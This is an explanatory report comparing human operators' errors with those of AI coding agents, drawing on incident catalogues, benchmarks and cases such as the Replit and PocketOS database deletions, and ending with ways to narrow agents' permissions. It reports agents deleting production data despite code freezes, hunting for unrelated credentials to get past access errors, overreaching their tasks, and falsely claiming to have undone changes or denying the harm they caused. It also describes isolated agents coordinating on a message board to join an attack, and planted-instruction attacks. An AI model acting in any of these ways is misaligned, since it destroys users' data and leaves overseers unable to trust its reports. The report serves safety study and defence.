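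Violations are especially hard to count. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) lists failure to follow established procedures as the leading cause of outages related to human error, and says inconsistent or unclear processes are also common. APMdigest's *Data Center Outages Becoming Less Frequent* reports that the share due to not following procedures rose by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025. A Chinese trade article, CBINEWS's *云服务中断成因正在发生变化，从电力故障转向配置和运营管理* (2026), repeats a figure of 58 percent from another industry summary and notes that the procedures may have been cumbersome, outdated or unclear.

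Uptime's figures cover only outages, so they don't measure how often staff depart from procedures when nothing goes wrong. If staff skipped a step in 58 percent of all jobs, investigators would find a skipped step before 58 percent of outages even if skipping made no difference. If staff skipped steps in only 5 percent of jobs, the same 58 percent would be strong evidence that skipping is dangerous.

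### The dispute over the label

Some safety researchers would drop "human error" as an explanation. In *Behind Human Error* (2010), David Woods, Sidney Dekker, Richard Cook and colleagues argue that the label is a judgement people make once they know how an event turned out. When the same action ends well, people call it something else, as they did at AWS, where engineers' removal of servers had been called maintenance for years.

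Their argument also draws on the idea of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. An investigator who knows that the disk failed will find the disk's messages in the log and wonder how anyone ignored them. The operators at Rutgers saw those messages among many others, several of which pointed elsewhere. On this view, the investigator's task is to find out why the action made sense to the operator at the time.

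An organisation that stops its inquiry at "human error" tends to retrain or punish someone and leave in place the tool that made the error easy. People who expect punishment also report fewer errors. This fits Gray's suspicion that operators kept quiet about their mistakes, although he did not measure it directly.

A control can still check or block an operator's action, whatever led to it. A limit on the command would have stopped the S3 outage, and recognizing this doesn't require blaming the engineer. In *Human-Aware Computer System Design*, Bianchini, Martin and colleagues argue that designers need to understand the causes, types and likelihoods of human errors to build systems that prevent, hide or at least tolerate them. Without classifying operators' actions, researchers would have trouble learning, for example, that configuration changes deserve more testing than password resets.

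The two sides would probably have chosen the same remedy in the S3 case, because AWS traced the harm to the operator's command and then changed the tool. They would be more likely to disagree about a skipped procedure, where one manager might order more training and another might rewrite the procedure. The critics seem right that a share such as 66 to 80 percent is a poor estimate of how many outages better-behaved operators would have avoided, but that doesn't mean controls on operators' actions are misplaced.

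### What usually limits the damage

Serious outages are less common than one might expect, given how readily people err. Gray was struck that, by his figures, a Tandem system ran for 31 years on average between critical administration errors. He credited careful administrators and a design that tolerated some of their errors. Several ordinary features of human work probably help too, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

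People work slowly, so someone who types one command and reads the result has a chance to see a problem before typing the next. In the Rutgers experiments, volunteers took an average of two hours and 20 minutes to move the database, and a display showed them how many requests the site was serving as they worked. A powerful tool removes the chance to catch a problem between commands, and AWS restored some of it by making its tool remove servers gradually. Noticing quickly is not always enough. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab stopped a deletion on the wrong server within seconds, but most of the data had already gone.

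People also hesitate to change something that works. Gray found that most Tandem customers were slow to install changes because they judged the risk too great. As a result, a high percentage of outages came from known faults that already had fixes. He recommended installing hardware fixes promptly, but software fixes only if the fault was causing outages.

Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that operators need experience with failure to run a system without failures, because it teaches them where the limits of safe operation lie. An engineer who has wiped the wrong machine is likely to check the machine's name next time. But that knowledge is lost when the engineer leaves, and new staff have few chances to acquire it during long periods without failures.

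Finally, colleagues notice errors that the operator misses. In the Rutgers experiments, one expert and one novice each left two identical server names in a configuration file, and neither could find the fault in about 20 minutes, so the researchers pointed it out. A colleague might have done the same. But colleagues who share a wrong diagnosis will not correct it, and people who must approve a long queue of changes grow tired of checking them. Colleagues also have no time to object to a command that finishes in a second.

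## How do the errors of AI agents differ?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives four reasons why an AI agent might do something dangerous in its 2026 engineering notes on the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the task but goes further than the user would have allowed.
- It makes an honest mistake about the blast radius, for example by taking a shared system for a private test copy.
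- It follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues some goal of its own against its user's wishes.

The first two are errors, the third is an attack, and the fourth is closer to malice. Anthropic's logged examples seem to belong to the first two. One agent deleted remote branches, which are versions of a project's code kept on a shared server. Another cancelled a job after guessing its name. A third got an access error and looked for other credentials. A permission system would have had grounds to block only the last agent, and only until it found a credential that worked.

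Misjudging an action's blast radius is a mistake in Reason's sense. Overeager actions are harder to classify because they look like violations, but often nobody has given the agent a rule to break. Most engineers would ask before deleting a colleague's branches, even if nobody had told them to ask.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders. The system was under a code freeze, which meant nobody was supposed to change it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user had told the agent many times to make no change without permission. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

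The freeze on changes existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent had production credentials and a task that seemed to require changing the database, so the access system would not have blocked the change. The agent may have disregarded the freeze, or it may not have realised that its commands would reach live data, because its development work shared a database with the live site. If it didn't realise this, a separate development database would remove the hazard. If it disregarded the freeze, a separate database would help only if the agent also lacked production credentials.

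Wang and colleagues tested the shared-database explanation by rebuilding the incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search function in a demonstration program during a code freeze. The project's documentation states that the tests and the live site use the same database. Running the tests recreates a table in that database, which wipes 1,206 records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

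Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. So an agent can destroy live data during a routine task such as running tests. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, asked for permission because of the freeze and wiped nothing in six sessions. The experiment suggests that a shared database is enough to cause such a deletion, but it can't establish what happened at Replit, because the researchers had neither the original conversation nor the company's logs.

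### How often do agents exceed their task?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that measures overeager actions on harmless requests. The researchers made about 7,500 runs across its 500 scenarios, using four agent products and six models, with the products' permission checks turned off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. An agent that tidies the folder by deleting all five files destroys those credentials.

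A program with fixed rules checks the record of each run for forbidden actions such as deleting that file. The researchers first tested each scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour. They kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one, since a scenario that traps both equally can't measure caution. Across the 15 combinations of product and model, agents exceeded their task in 10.8 percent of runs on average. The true figure may be lower, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable, and the program had missed no violations.

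The best-known result comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios, each with two versions that are identical except that one omits a passage saying what the user consents to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded the task when the passage was included, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1 percent) without it. When it ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9 percent with the passage to 15.8 percent without it.

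The evidence is convincing about the direction of this effect but not about its size. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In the 500 scenarios, where the wording, files and other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Another model's rate on the smaller set, without the consent passage, was 21.1 percent in one series of runs and 6.6 percent in another. The result still matters for testing, because an agent that looks careful when the prompt lists its limits may be less careful when a user doesn't think to list them.

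A second benchmark, by a largely overlapping team, gave a higher figure. In *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four products with five models each made 10,000 runs, and 1,951 of them (19.51 percent) included an overeager action. It would be wrong to conclude that agents exceed one in five ordinary requests, for three reasons:

- As the runs proceed, the software learns which kinds of scenario trip up a particular agent and spends part of its remaining runs on them.
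- It adds text or files that push the agent towards overreaching.
- It counts any unrequested file that the agent adds or removes, including changes the user would have accepted.

Qu and colleagues accordingly call the 19.51 percent an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can provoke the fault.

The two benchmarks also rank the safety of products differently. OpenHands, an open-source agent product, had the lowest overreach rates of the four products in OverEager-Gen and the highest in SNARE. With Sonnet 4.6, it overreached in 1.1 percent of runs in the first benchmark and 42.8 percent in the second. Both teams conclude that the product around the model, which supplies its tools and controls when it consults the user, affects the rate more than the model does. That may well be right, but these figures conflict too much for a company to choose a product by them yet.

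### Errors in ordinary use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, rather than the situations that researchers prepare for benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then used a second pass to discard those that the conversation didn't support. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

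In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent broke a limit that the developer had stated. It misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, misreported its own work in 23 percent, and went beyond the stated scope in 10 percent. An episode can count in more than one category. So agents broke stated limits more often than they overstepped unstated ones, at least among the errors that developers complained about. The 10 percent figure could be too low, because a developer is more likely to notice a broken instruction than an extra change that nobody had mentioned.

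Tang and colleagues report that 90.5 percent of these errors wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, rather than causing irreversible damage. That figure relies on the language model's severity labels, which were the least reliable in the study and matched the experts' in only 64 percent of cases. The data don't include errors that developers fixed silently or never noticed.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use. It rated 326 of these, or 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. The AI violated the user's instructions in 40 percent of the failures, performed destructive operations in 25 percent, and got around access controls in 18 percent. More than 65 percent of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and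 configuration, which require permission to change things.

In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a large commercial database at $375 a month and gave no warning about the price. Six months later, the developer got a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A spending limit would have caught this error, but no permission check would have.

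In another incident, the user told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, then falsely claimed to have changed it back. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 86 incidents with such unsupported claims. They call this pattern "deception" but make no claim about what the model intended. Whatever their cause, false reports are a serious problem for an organisation that relies on detecting errors. A person who deletes the wrong file is often the first to raise the alarm, whereas an agent that falsely reports success delays the discovery of its error.

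The large difference between the two studies in the share of severe errors seems to come mainly from how they collected errors. Developers routinely correct an agent in conversation, but they write a public bug report when something has gone badly wrong. The severity scales also differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Al Hasan and Biswas caution that their percentages describe reported incidents and aren't failure rates per task.

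Wang and colleagues assembled the broadest catalogue, with 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It covers coding agents along with agents that browse the web, manage email or make payments. The most common cause across the whole catalogue is a planted instruction, but that changes when one counts only the 72 incidents that did harm in real use:

| Cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real harm |
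|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a planted instruction | 82 | 2 |
| It took a high-impact step that people would normally have to confirm (unchecked authority) | 27 | 21 |
| It left the scope of its task (goal overreach) | 27 | 10 |
| It acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount (wrong target) | 25 | 23 |
| It broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

The columns differ because 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and 76 of those used planted instructions. Of the 72 incidents with real harm, 62 had no attacker. Small differences in the table mean little, because language models assigned the causes from summaries, and when another model labelled the 72 incidents afresh, it chose the same cause in 55. But changing a few labels wouldn't alter the main result, which is that most of the harm agents are known to have done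 in practice so far came from errors.

Some of the original reports were wrong. Wang and colleagues started with 253 incidents and had to correct 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted two more. In one of those, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

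### Why agents take the harmful step

Incident reports rarely explain why an agent acted as it did, and the agent's own account may be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues replicated incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. To look for causes, the researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that lacked the suspected hazard, and ran five models three times in each version. The models did harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. The researchers could also run the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications. It did harm in 12 percent of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models on the same replications.

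These rates can't predict how often agents err at work, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already failed. But they show that removing the hazard removes nearly all of the harm. Not every replication reproduced the original error. In the one based on Amazon's Kiro incident, none of the models tested deleted anything. Public reports describe the Kiro agent's command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the context.

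They then took 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose again five times from just before the harmful step. They repeated this with one element changed, such as an added warning. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the task's pressure on the agent, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning at least halved it whether the warning came early or late, which suggests that the agent hadn't seen the hazard. These two groups overlap. In 42 others, the agent repeated the step even after a warning immediately before it.

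An agent may have the relevant facts and still fail to see the danger. For example, it may be told that the tests share the production database but not work out that running them will wipe it. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 164 harmful sessions. In 64, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, such as a list of files with no contents. It didn't name the danger before acting in any of the 164. In another experiment, a note stating the hazard and its consequence cut harm by Sonnet 4.6 to 1 session in 40, compared with 58 percent of sessions when the note stated only the fact. When the user's rule was repeated, the five models still caused harm in 67 to 80 percent of sessions.

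People fail in this way too, like the experts in the Rutgers experiments who ignored a failing disk's error messages. The experiments on people and on AI agents differ too much to show which group is worse at drawing such inferences.

### People, agents and scripts compared

The table compares people, agents and fixed scripts on six points. "Measured" means that experiments have tested the claim about agents. The difference between agents and people has not been measured on any of the six points.

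| | People | AI agents | Fixed scripts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually read one result before typing the next command | Can run long series of commands without a pause | Run at machine speed | Argued |
| Fatigue | Attention fades | Don't tire, but can lose instructions in long sessions | None | Argued, with recorded cases of lost instructions |
| Hesitation | Often stop when something looks odd | Often carry on past visible signs of danger | Stop only where the programmer wrote a check | Measured for agents, argued for people |
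| Unstated limits | Learn many from colleagues and experience | Overreach more when nobody states the limits | Do only what the code specifies | Measured for agents, argued for people |
| Variation between runs | Vary with attention and experience | Can act differently in identical situations | Same result from the same input and state | Measured for agents |
| Shared faults | Differ, though colleagues may share a wrong belief | Copies of a model share its tendencies | Every copy has the same defect | Measured across models, argued for copies |

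An AI agent's speed matters less for a single command than for a series of them. The Cursor coding agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026 reportedly took nine seconds, but a person who typed the same command would have lost the data just as fast. However, an agent can follow one bad command with ten more while its user is reading the first line of output, and a company can run hundreds of agents at once.

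Agents also have something like a lapse. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so long-running agents replace older parts of a conversation with a summary. In one incident that Wang and colleagues list, a user told an assistant called OpenClaw to suggest deletions without making them. The assistant lost that instruction when it summarized the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled 89 incidents "contextual forgetting". These peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to 5 in January 2026. Models that can take in more text may explain the decline, but the reports don't record model versions consistently enough to confirm it.

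The hardest row to interpret is the one on variation. In the 208 harmful sessions, Wang and colleagues classed only 14 as rare slips, in which the model usually chose differently when given the same moment again. In the rest, it mostly repeated the harmful step, or a change to the situation explained it. That would make agents' errors more like mistakes, in Reason's sense, than slips. But the design of the study favours this result. Suppose that an agent makes a certain slip once in 1,000 sessions. Five models with three sessions each would have about a

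15 × 0.001 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percent, chance of showing it even once. So rare slips would hardly ever have entered the sample. They could still do a lot of damage at a company whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day, where the same rate would produce about ten a day.

Variation also makes agents harder to test than scripts. A script that deletes the wrong folder will do so whenever the input and the state of the system are the same, so an engineer who finds the defect can correct it and run the case again to confirm the repair. One good run gives much less assurance about an agent. In a replication involving a wiki, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 12 of 30 sessions, or 40 percent. Someone who tried it three times would see no harm at all with a probability of

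0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or more than one time in five.

Scripts are predictable, but they only check for problems that their programmers anticipated. A script without the right check would delete a folder that contains this morning's orders, whereas an agent might notice the orders first. Agents may therefore prevent some errors that scripts would make, but incident catalogues don't record the disasters that agents avoid.

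Many agents can share a fault, because if a company runs 100 copies of one model, all of them have the same tendencies. Some faults are also shared by models from different suppliers. Wang and colleagues tested five models from four suppliers. All five did harm in 18 of the 108 replications, and none did in 51. If every session had carried the same independent 25 percent risk, roughly the average, all five would be expected to do harm in about seven replications, and none in only one or two. The danger was concentrated in particular situations. The researchers calculated that differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2 percent.

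One such situation involved files stored in Apple's iCloud. A Mac can keep an empty placeholder for a file whose contents are online. An agent that reorganises documents by copying the placeholders and deleting the originals destroys the contents. Codex CLI and Claude Code, running models from different companies, both did this in three sessions out of three, so replacing one with the other would not have prevented the error.

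Agents can also lead one another into errors. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with large numbers of agents that were supposed to be isolated. The research organisation METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No attacker directed them. Wang and colleagues reproduced only the first step, in which agents with an impossible task seek help from others. Their agents lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of 35 agents posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 posted, although the board was still running. People also copy one another's errors, but a team of engineers rarely has 1,200 members working on the same problem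 at once.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared people and AI agents on the same operations tasks, on the same system, with the same permissions. Without such a study, nobody can say which makes more errors per task or whose errors do more damage.

Counting incidents can't fill the gap. Let *N* be the number of actions that a group of operators takes, *p* the share that do harm, and *r* the share of harmful actions that become public. The number of public incidents is then

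*N* × *p* × *r*.

Catalogues of incidents give only the product of three numbers, which are the number of actions, the share of actions that do harm, and the share of harmful actions that become public. Suppose that people take a million actions, that one in 10,000 does harm, and that 10 percent of the harmful actions become public. People would then have 10 public incidents. Suppose also that agents take five million actions and that only one in 20,000 does harm, but that 40 percent of the harmful actions become public because harm done by an AI agent is more newsworthy. Agents would then have 100 public incidents, ten times as many as people, even though each of their actions was half as likely to do harm.

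The figures are invented, and other figures would favour people. The same problem affects trends. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more error-prone, or people may have used them more, given them broader permissions or reported their failures more readily. Tang and colleagues know how many sessions they examined, so their session study comes closer to giving a rate. They found that the overall rate of trouble declined over time, but they have no matching record of people doing the same work.

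Even a count of all actions wouldn't make the comparison fair if people and agents did different jobs. A company might give agents the routine changes and keep the dangerous ones for its best engineers, who would then have the worse record. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by repeating the Rutgers experiment with agents, using the same tasks, instructions and permissions, and measuring the errors and resulting damage in the same way.

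The rarer errors are, the more attempts such a test needs. If operators erred about once per attempt, as the Rutgers volunteers did, a few dozen attempts per group might reveal a large difference. Serious errors are presumably much rarer on systems that the operators know well. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent would take about 2,300 attempts per group, by the usual statistical standards. At two hours per attempt, the people would need about 4,600 hours, while the agents could work in parallel at much lower cost. The expense of testing people may be one reason there is much more data on agents' errors than on comparable errors by people.

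## How far can an operator's permissions be narrowed?

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but disagree about the permissions.

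### The PocketOS deletion

The events ran as follows.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a credential wasn't the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.
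3. It sent the token and the volume's identifier to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API deleted the volume at once and asked for no confirmation.
4. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared along with it. By Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later did recover it, as Crane announced in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

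The accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote, quoting Railway's own documentation, that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted together. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The recovery supports Railway's claim that the data survived. But the customer couldn't see the backups, and Railway couldn't confirm them for a day and a half, so they were of little use on the Saturday.

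Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complained that at Railway "every token is effectively root" (root is an account that may do anything). Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, but he conceded that the token-creation process hadn't made the choice obvious. Three months earlier, Railway (2026) had said that users who connected outside tools had to pick the right scope and hope they had got the permissions right.

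Railway and Crane are each partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for one environment within a project. It describes no way to limit what a token can do within that area, except for outside applications, whose users approve particular permissions. A token for staging alone would have stopped the deletion, as Railway implies. But Crane needed to manage web addresses, presumably those of the live service. If so, even the narrowest of these tokens would have had to work in production, and nothing in the documentation suggests that it couldn't have deleted a volume there.

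Tokens limited to particular actions were not unusual by then. DigitalOcean (2024) had moved from tokens that could either read everything or change everything to tokens that could be restricted to tasks such as creating a server. Cloudflare (2026) offered a token that could end users' sessions without wider control over an organisation's settings.

### Where narrower access would have stopped it

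At each step some narrower permission would have interrupted the agent, and each has a circumstance in which it would have failed.

| What the agent did | What would have stopped it | When that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Searched files for a token | Read access to the task's own folder only | If the token was in that folder |
| Used a token left on the machine | A token that expires after an hour | If the developer had created it within that hour |
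| Deleted a volume with a token meant for domains | A token limited to changing domains | If the agent had wanted to delete a domain |
| Reached production from a staging task | A token limited to staging | If the developer also kept a production token on the machine |
| Deleted the volume | A deletion lock | If the same token could remove the lock |
| Deleted the backups with it | A separate permission for deleting backups | If the same token carried both permissions |

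A deletion lock is a setting that stops a resource from being deleted until somebody removes the lock. It works well against slips, because the operator has to remove the lock as a separate step. An agent that has already searched for an access token may treat the lock as one more obstacle and remove it. The lock is much stronger if removing it requires a permission the agent doesn't have.

Many companies also keep staging and production in separate accounts. A credential for one then doesn't work in the other, whatever its role allows, and nobody has to write a correct rule for each resource. Separate accounts would probably have been the best single protection for PocketOS, provided that the developer's machine held no production credential. That condition is hard to meet, because the same person often works in both accounts.

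Roles can also look narrower than they are. Railway's *Access groups* feature lets a company decide which people may reach which projects. But a workspace token isn't tied to a person, so it reaches every project in the workspace even when the feature is on, and Railway advises treating such a token as administrator access. An engineer with a carefully limited role could still reach every project by using a workspace token left in a file.

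Railway responded by delaying permanent deletion rather than narrowing permissions. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), a volume deleted through the API now remains recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did when a person deleted it through the website. Abdelwahab wrote that the problem therefore can't happen again, which is fair for deleted volumes. But an account token still grants all of its owner's permissions, and the delay doesn't help recover a database that an agent has filled with wrong values.

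### One policy and three actions

Suppose that a company writes this policy for its coding agent:

1. The agent may read and change anything in staging.
2. Until six o'clock today, the agent may add and remove web addresses in production.
3. The agent may never delete a volume, whatever any other rule allows.

The system refuses everything that no rule mentions. The first two rules are grants and the third is an explicit denial, which overrides any grant. For an action *a*, the check is

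permit(*a*) = grant(*a*) and not deny(*a*).

The agent first tries to delete a volume in staging. Rule 1 grants this and rule 3 denies it, so the system refuses. If the volume was no longer needed, the refusal is a false positive and somebody else has to delete it.

Next the agent tries to delete the production volume, as the PocketOS agent did. No rule grants this, so the attempt would fail even without the denial in rule 3. The denial is needed later, when an administrator gives the agent a wider role during an outage and forgets to remove it. The wider role would permit the deletion, but rule 3 still blocks it. Permissions tend to grow through additions like this, which is a good reason to write denials for the few actions whose damage nobody could repair.

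At five o'clock the agent mistakenly removes the live booking site's address instead of a retired site's address. Rule 2 permits the removal, so customers can't reach the site. The system would have refused the same removal an hour later.

The time limit helps more than this last case suggests. If the agent needs rule 2 for half an hour a week, a permission granted only for that task exists for 0.3 percent of the week (0.5 of 168 hours), while a standing permission exists for all of it. The short grant removes nearly every chance for the agent to touch production addresses while doing something else, as happened in the PocketOS case. It does not prevent errors during the half hour.

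The policy also has a gap that the arithmetic doesn't reflect. All three rules apply only to "the agent". If the agent finds its user's token in a file and uses it, the hosting company treats the request as the user's, and none of the rules apply.

### Telling an agent from its user

On the AWS security blog, AWS warns that developers often let agents use their own administrator credentials, shared roles or even production roles. Companies made those permissions broad on the assumption that a person's judgement would restrain their use. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should at most inherit its employee's permissions and will often need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). In the notation of sets, what the agent may do is

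(what its user may do) ∩ (what the task needs).

In the Cost Explorer outage, by the Financial Times's account, Kiro had the whole of the first set.

The access system can apply the second set only if it can recognize when a request comes from an agent. AWS previewed identities for this purpose in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that every agent, and every sub-agent it starts, will receive a verifiable identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains that the service running the agent confirms its identity, so companies can distinguish two agents with the same role and write access rules for each. The preview covers two AWS services that run programs in the cloud. It would not cover an agent on a developer's machine, where the PocketOS agent found its token.

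In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, the software engineer Aidan Steele (2026) describes a way to mark credentials issued to agents on laptops. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex attach a session number to the programs they start. A program that issues credentials can check for this number and, if it finds one, mark the credential as belonging to an agent. Steele points out that agents generally don't try to hide. That makes the method reasonable against errors, though an attacker could simply remove the number. The method also works only when an agent requests a credential, and the PocketOS agent used an existing one that it found.

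Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself narrow its permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role keeps all of that role's access, however the agent is identified. Every system the agent can reach also has to recognize that identity. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that the harder problem is outside AWS, where a large company's agents run across several clouds and products. PocketOS, though small, had the same difficulty because its agent, model and database came from three different companies.

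### Permissions for a single task

Researchers have tried to work out which permissions a task needs without asking an administrator to list them each time. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues built a language for rules about an agent's tool calls (requests by the model to run a program outside itself). A rule can depend on the contents of the call as well as on the tool, so a company might allow an agent to send payments only to a listed supplier. A language model can draft the rules from the user's request and revise them as the work proceeds, while ordinary software enforces them.

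Progent's experiments measured how well it stopped attacks, mostly planted instructions. I expect its enforcement to work against errors too, since the software blocks a forbidden call whatever led to it. I'm less confident about how the rules are drafted, because the model that writes them may misread the request in the same way as the agent.

*MiniScope* (2025), by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, keeps the language model out of the permission decision. It works out which of an application's permissions include others, uses this to find narrow permissions that cover the calls an agent plans to make, and asks the user to grant them, much as a phone asks whether an app may use the camera. On artificial tasks based on ten popular applications, it added only 1 to 6 percent to the time the agents took. However, because MiniScope fits permissions to the agent's planned calls, it would still request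 permission to delete a volume if the agent had wrongly decided to delete it, and the user's answer would be the only protection.

The set of tools can also change during a task. While an agent diagnoses a fault, the software around it can offer only tools that read, then add a tool for restarting servers once the diagnosis is finished. Withholding a tool restricts the agent only if the remaining tools are too narrow to do the same job. The PocketOS agent didn't need a special deletion tool because it could use a general command for sending web requests.

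### Zero Touch Production

Google went further and took most direct access away from its engineers. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues at Google, calls this approach Zero Touch Production. Every change to production must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made by a person through an emergency route that leaves an audit record.

For the second route, Google uses what it calls safe proxies. An engineer sends a command to the proxy and has no permission to send it to the server directly. The proxy checks who sent the command and what it would do, then records it before passing it on. It can also require a colleague's approval or slow the change down. A limit like the one AWS added after the S3 outage could be built into such a proxy and protect many tools at once.

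Google estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages the company evaluated. This is Google's own judgement, made with hindsight, and it doesn't separate outages that would have been prevented from those that would only have been smaller.

Operators caused 19 to 36 percent of outages at the three internet services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied. If Google's share were similar, the 13 percent of outages that Zero Touch Production would have helped with would equal about a third to two thirds of those caused by operators. The comparison is loose, because the companies and decades differ, but it suggests that 13 percent is less disappointing than it looks.

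A defect in the automation can affect every server it manages. Engineers also can't make ordinary changes while the proxy is down, which is one reason for the emergency route. Because of that route, somebody always keeps broad permissions in reserve.

### What a proof about a policy establishes

Policies grow long, and people who read them miss things. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service meant to address this. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks an agent from every tool and network destination that the company hasn't allowed. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach, and people approve them. Greenlight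 enforces the rules outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't switch enforcement off. An earlier AWS product, announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), already turned plain-language rules into formal ones and checked every tool call against them.

The new element is automated reasoning, which means using logic to settle a question about every possible action at once. Let *P*(*a*) mean that the policy permits action *a*, and *R*(*a*) that the action obeys some requirement. The proof establishes that

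for every *a*, if *P*(*a*) then *R*(*a*).

The software looks for a counterexample, an action that the policy permits and the requirement forbids. For the three-rule policy above and the requirement that the agent never deletes a volume, a counterexample would be a volume deletion by the agent that rule 3 doesn't cover. Rule 3 covers all such deletions, so no counterexample exists, however many volumes the company has or later creates. Testing could not establish this, because each test tries only one action.

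This works best for narrow properties that people can state exactly. An older AWS feature uses the same technique to guarantee that a storage area doesn't grant unrestricted access to the public. Rungta of AWS, quoted in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), said the guarantee holds even as AWS adds new products.

Suppose the company actually wanted the agent never to destroy stored data. The proof about volumes is still correct, but the agent can empty a staging database by dropping its tables, because rule 1 lets it change anything in staging. The company wrote down a weaker requirement than it intended, and nobody can discover this from a proof until someone writes down the stronger one. The proof also doesn't show whether a permitted action is wise, since the agent could remove the booking site's address without breaking any rule.

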